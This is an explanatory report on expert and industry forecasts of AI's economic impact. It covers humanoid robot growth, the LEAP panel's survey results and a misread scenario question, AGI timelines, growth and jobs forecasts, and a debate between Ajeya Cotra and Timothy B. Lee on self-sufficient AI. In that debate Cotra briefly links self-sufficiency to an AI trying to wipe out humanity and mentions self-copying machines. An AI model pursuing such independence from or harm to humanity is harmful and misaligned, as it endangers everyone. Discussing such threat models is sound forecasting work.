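The forecasts in the table imply very different rates of growth. Suppose 20,000 humanoids were in use at the start of 2026, a guess based on the roughly 5,000 that each of the two biggest suppliers shipped in 2025. The number would have to double about 17 times, or once every two years, to reach 3 billion by 2060. It would have to double every six or seven months for American homes to have 13 million by the end of 2030.

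For comparison, Brooks cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, doubling about every 26 months. He calls that a very high rate for any complex technology. Bank of America's forecast needs slightly faster growth, kept up for four times as long. The forecast for American homes needs numbers to double in a quarter of the time, starting with machines that hardly anyone has yet put to work in a home.

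Fortune (2026) reports that the bank acknowledges technical, regulatory and economic obstacles. It also says that researchers in Silicon Valley are more cautious about timing than those in China, where government mandates and large-scale manufacturing are speeding up deployment. Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) who had studied in Asia likewise expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than other respondents did.

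Deliveries will be easier to check than abilities, but they may not show that a robot can do the work itself. 1X began taking orders for NEO in late 2025, and in January 2026 it expected to ship the first robots to American homes that year, according to The Robot Report (2026). Brooks wrote in the same month that every humanoid maker's plan for customers' homes involved a remote person operating the robot. If he was right, a company could deliver its robots as promised while relying on remote operators to do much of the work. Such a service might still be worth paying for, and it would produce the varied household recordings that researchers lack.

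In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that several heads of humanoid robot companies thought the machines were overhyped. Pras Velagapudi, the technology chief of Agility Robotics, said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid that also does useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, called humanoids the right idea with inadequate technology and compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. Velagapudi's remark is the stronger evidence, because his company sells humanoids and had nothing to gain by saying this. Weave's home robot is a different type, a mobile machine with two arms, so Dogrusoz was also criticising his competitors.

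## Do experts expect AI to transform the economy soon?

The typical AI expert expects AI to matter about as much as electricity or the car by 2040, but doesn't expect the American economy to grow much faster than usual before 2030. The heads of AI companies expect much larger effects, and expect them much sooner. One reason for doubt is that so much work is physical, so software alone may not be able to transform an economy. Roboticists don't think general-purpose robots are close.

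### What the LEAP panel expects by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is the best source on these questions. Its 339 experts include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. According to Murphy and colleagues, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, nearly three times as long as ESPAI respondents spent on theirs. The table gives some of the LEAP experts' forecasts for the United States.

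| | Earlier level | Median expert's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours that generative AI assists | 4.1% | 18% |
| Share of electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% |
| Share of adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |

These are large increases, but AI can assist with an hour of work without changing it much. If people got a quarter more done in each assisted hour, using AI in 18% of hours would raise total output by 4.5%, compared with about 1% in late 2024. Spread over six years, the difference would add a little under 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, which economists would notice but few people would call a transformation.

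The experts' forecasts may also have been too low because they were given a low estimate of how much AI was already being used. The institute told them that AI was assisting 2% of work hours, but the researchers who produced that figure later revised it upwards. The median forecast of 18% is nine times the original figure but only about four times the revised one.

The experts disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them expect drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expect less than 10%. Murphy and colleagues calculate that about half the total variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's uncertainty.

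Profession explains almost none of this. The institute compared pairs of expert groups, such as economists and computer scientists, 408 times. It found 32 statistically significant differences, and about 20 would be expected by chance. This is evidence against the common idea that economists are sceptics and people in the industry are enthusiasts. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members work for one of five leading AI companies, so the panel can't show what most staff at those companies think.

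### The 23% that was not a probability

The panel's most quoted result is about the overall pace of AI progress. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer treatments by itself. In its first results, published in November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

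The institute had actually asked the experts a different question: what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the discrepancy, and the blogger titotal worked out why it matters. The percentage of panelists expected to choose "rapid" is not the probability of rapid progress. In an election, for example, a forecaster might expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win.

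The two are related. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, h the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and f the share who would choose it anyway if it hadn't. The share of panelists the expert should expect to choose "rapid" is then

s = p × h + (1 − p) × f

An answer of 23% could come from people with very different beliefs.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress was rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it wasn't | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
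|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Few panelists are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long with its scenarios, and at least one superforecaster has admitted misreading it. Nobody can tell how many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, but if many did, the original wording may have been roughly correct.

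The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast that progress will be "rapid", but that it can count the panelists' votes in 2030 and see who predicted them best. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that the report's main findings don't depend on this question. titotal accepts both points but would also have asked the experts directly how likely they thought each scenario was.

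Bouchard's other objection, which the correction doesn't address, is that the slow scenario is itself ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly and with occasional human guidance. Anyone who expects less still has to choose "slow" as the closest match, so the 28% includes both people who expect steady progress and people who expect AI to stall.

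### As big as electricity, or as big as farming?

The institute avoided some of these problems by asking how AI would compare with past inventions. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for the most important technology of a decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is for the most important of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for the most important of a millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as great as the rise of humans.

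Panelists divided 100% among the levels according to where they thought AI would be in 2040. The institute first asked the question in the summer of 2025 and repeated it between 20 April and 11 May 2026. These are the average answers from the repeat survey, with the first column calculated as the remainder.

| | Level 7 or lower | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 35% | 24% | 11% |
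| Superforecasters | 34.5% | 34% | 23% | 8.5% |

The average expert gives a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040, up from 63% in the first survey. The estimated chance of level 9 or above rose only from 32% to 35%.

Some people joined or left between the two surveys, so the fairest comparison follows those who answered both. Each person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability they gave each one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the mean expected level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 among these experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and only slightly among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts at first, but the gap between the two groups has shrunk by about half.

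Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, about 40 raised their forecast by more than a full level and about 29 lowered it by as much. The rapid spread of coding agents between the surveys may explain some of the rises, but it doesn't explain why so many people lowered their forecasts. More than a quarter of the panel moved that far in nine months, so their views about 2040 are probably not very firm.

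The experts did converge on level 8. The share who thought it the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters also changed, from level 7 in 2025 to level 8.

### A date for AGI that leaves out physical work

In the same survey, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

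The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance but expected it slightly earlier, in 2047.

People often quote the year 2050 without its condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition is met gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance does not reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

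The panel's date is also slightly later than 2047, the year ESPAI respondents gave in 2023 for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. The institute's definition is strict in other ways, since AI falling short in one profession is enough to delay AGI, and most of the panel must agree that it has arrived. But waiting for robots does not explain the experts' late date.

Comparing the two forecasts also shows that most experts don't think AI must reach AGI to be as important as electricity. They give AI a 70% chance of becoming that important by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of reaching AGI by then.

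### Why better AI might barely raise growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked how AI would affect economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They too used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

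| | Chance of the rapid scenario | Expected yearly growth by 2030 | Growth by 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth by 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one that grows by 2.5% doubles in 28. The faster rate would be a real gain, but it's within the range that Americans have already experienced.

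Even in the rapid scenario, where robots could do nearly all industrial work by 2030, the median economist would expect growth at a rate the country last sustained for a decade between 1992 and 2001. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Gains in one industry may not help much if another still depends on scarce human labour. An ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration could also offset some of the benefit.

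The economists do expect rapid AI progress to have large effects on jobs and wealth. They predict that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, equivalent to 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of Americans would own 80% of the nation's wealth, a share they last reached in 1939.

Respondents who forecast high growth did so mainly because they expected AI to produce scientific discoveries that would outweigh every obstacle, perhaps before 2030. Economists on both sides agreed that faster research was AI's most promising route to growth.

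Karger and colleagues find that the experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will come. If progress is rapid, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for economic growth in 2050 range from 3.1% to 10% a year. The economy would double in about 23 years at the lower rate and in about seven at the higher one. Better benchmark scores won't settle that disagreement, because the experts making these forecasts are already assuming rapid progress in AI.

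### What the heads of AI companies say

Company heads gave much earlier dates in 2025.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably by January 2029, when Donald Trump's term ends |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |
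| Elon Musk, xAI and Tesla | August 2025 | AI and robots replacing all jobs by 2030 is "about right" |

Different definitions of AGI explain some of the gap between them and the panel. A system could be better than most people at most things and still fail the institute's test, which requires 90th-percentile performance in every non-physical occupation. Hassabis's range also overlaps with the panel's, since the experts give AGI roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039.

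Differing definitions can't explain the gap between job forecasts. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The economists expect about 6% even in the rapid scenario. LEAP's median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% that past trends imply.

Company heads see new models before outsiders do and know how quickly customers are buying. They also need to raise enormous sums, as carmakers did when they promised driverless cars for 2020. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI research, some LEAP panelists called the high valuations and the rush to build data centres a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies raise revenue dramatically without hiring.

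Many researchers also doubt that the companies' main method will be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). TechSpot reports that 76% thought adding computing power and data to current systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticised the vast sums that companies spend on this approach.

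The survey doesn't show when these researchers expect AGI. Someone could think that bigger versions of today's models will fall short and still expect a new method within five years. What counts as a current approach is also unclear, since companies keep changing how they train models as well as making them bigger. The Decoder reports that 67% of respondents came from universities, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion inside the companies. Everyone answered before coding agents became common.

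AAAI also asked whether the public's idea of AI matches reality, for a chapter that Gizmodo reports was chaired by Rodney Brooks. According to Best of AI's summary, *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* (2025), 79% of respondents saw a mismatch that hinders research. The public may overrate what AI can do now, but on most LEAP questions it expects less progress than the experts do.

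### Does transformation have to wait for robots?

Suppose that half of all working hours are spent on physical tasks, that the economy needs physical and non-physical work in fixed proportions, and that software can do all the non-physical work at almost no cost. Everyone who did that work could then move to physical work, and output would double. If that took ten years, growth would average about 7% a year, nearly three times the economists' forecast. Growth would then stop because nobody would be left to move. In this simplified case, software could cause a boom without robots but couldn't sustain it. The boom would also require accountants to become builders and nurses, which many of them would resist.

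Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debate the extreme case, self-sufficient AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra uses the term for AI systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. This matters to her partly because an AI trying to wipe out humanity would seem to need this ability first. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

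Their main disagreement is about why humanoid robots aren't useful yet. Cotra suspects that the hardware is adequate but the AI controlling it is poor, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. She expects physical skills to develop the way language did. Companies first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, then trained AI on very broad data and got systems that could hold conversations, write essays and code.

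Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. Like Brooks, he finds robot hands far inferior to human ones, and he adds that robots wear out. A human body heals when it is cut and can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. Even a simpler robot has spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the conversation, he saw the company Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunches across a university campus, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere.

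Cotra asked Lee whether, once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough, he would accept a forecast based on production doubling every year. With 10,000 robots in the first year, ten years of doubling would produce about 10 million. She thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so that might be enough. But if each robot lasted just a week, only about 100,000 would be working at the end. Lee accepts that manufacturing trends are predictable once they start, but he doubts that anyone can predict when robots will become durable and cheap to repair.

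Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of workers who knew which settings keep a particular machine running would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on that work, because chips are scarce and making more of them is very profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

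Her second answer relies on AI becoming much better at learning. If AI systems took over AI research, they might find ways for robots to learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Cotra adds that superintelligent systems might skip ordinary robots by directing laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule that out, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

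The benefit of faster research depends on how much of the delay is due to research. If general-purpose robots need ten years of research followed by ten years of building factories and supply chains, doing the research ten times faster cuts the wait from 20 years to 11. Doing it a hundred times faster saves less than one more year. AI could also speed up the building, for instance by designing robots that are easier to make, but each design would still need testing on real objects, and each factory would still take time to build.

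METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on part of this argument. They asked forecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and whether broad changes to society would follow. To make the question precise, they measured progress by growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in the methods that use it. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently from the researchers. As with LEAP's scenarios, it is hard to find out what experts think about a chain of events that none of them has seen.

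Despite his doubts about self-sufficient AI, Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person carrying parts to the robot or repairing it. If machines did 95% of every job, each worker could produce 20 times as much. Even spread over his 50-year timeline, output per worker would grow by about 6% a year. He also thinks AI could run a whole society's decisions a decade or more before robots can replace people, by instructing workers who wear cameras and earpieces. He hopes nobody would put up with this, and thinks it would require tens of millions of people.
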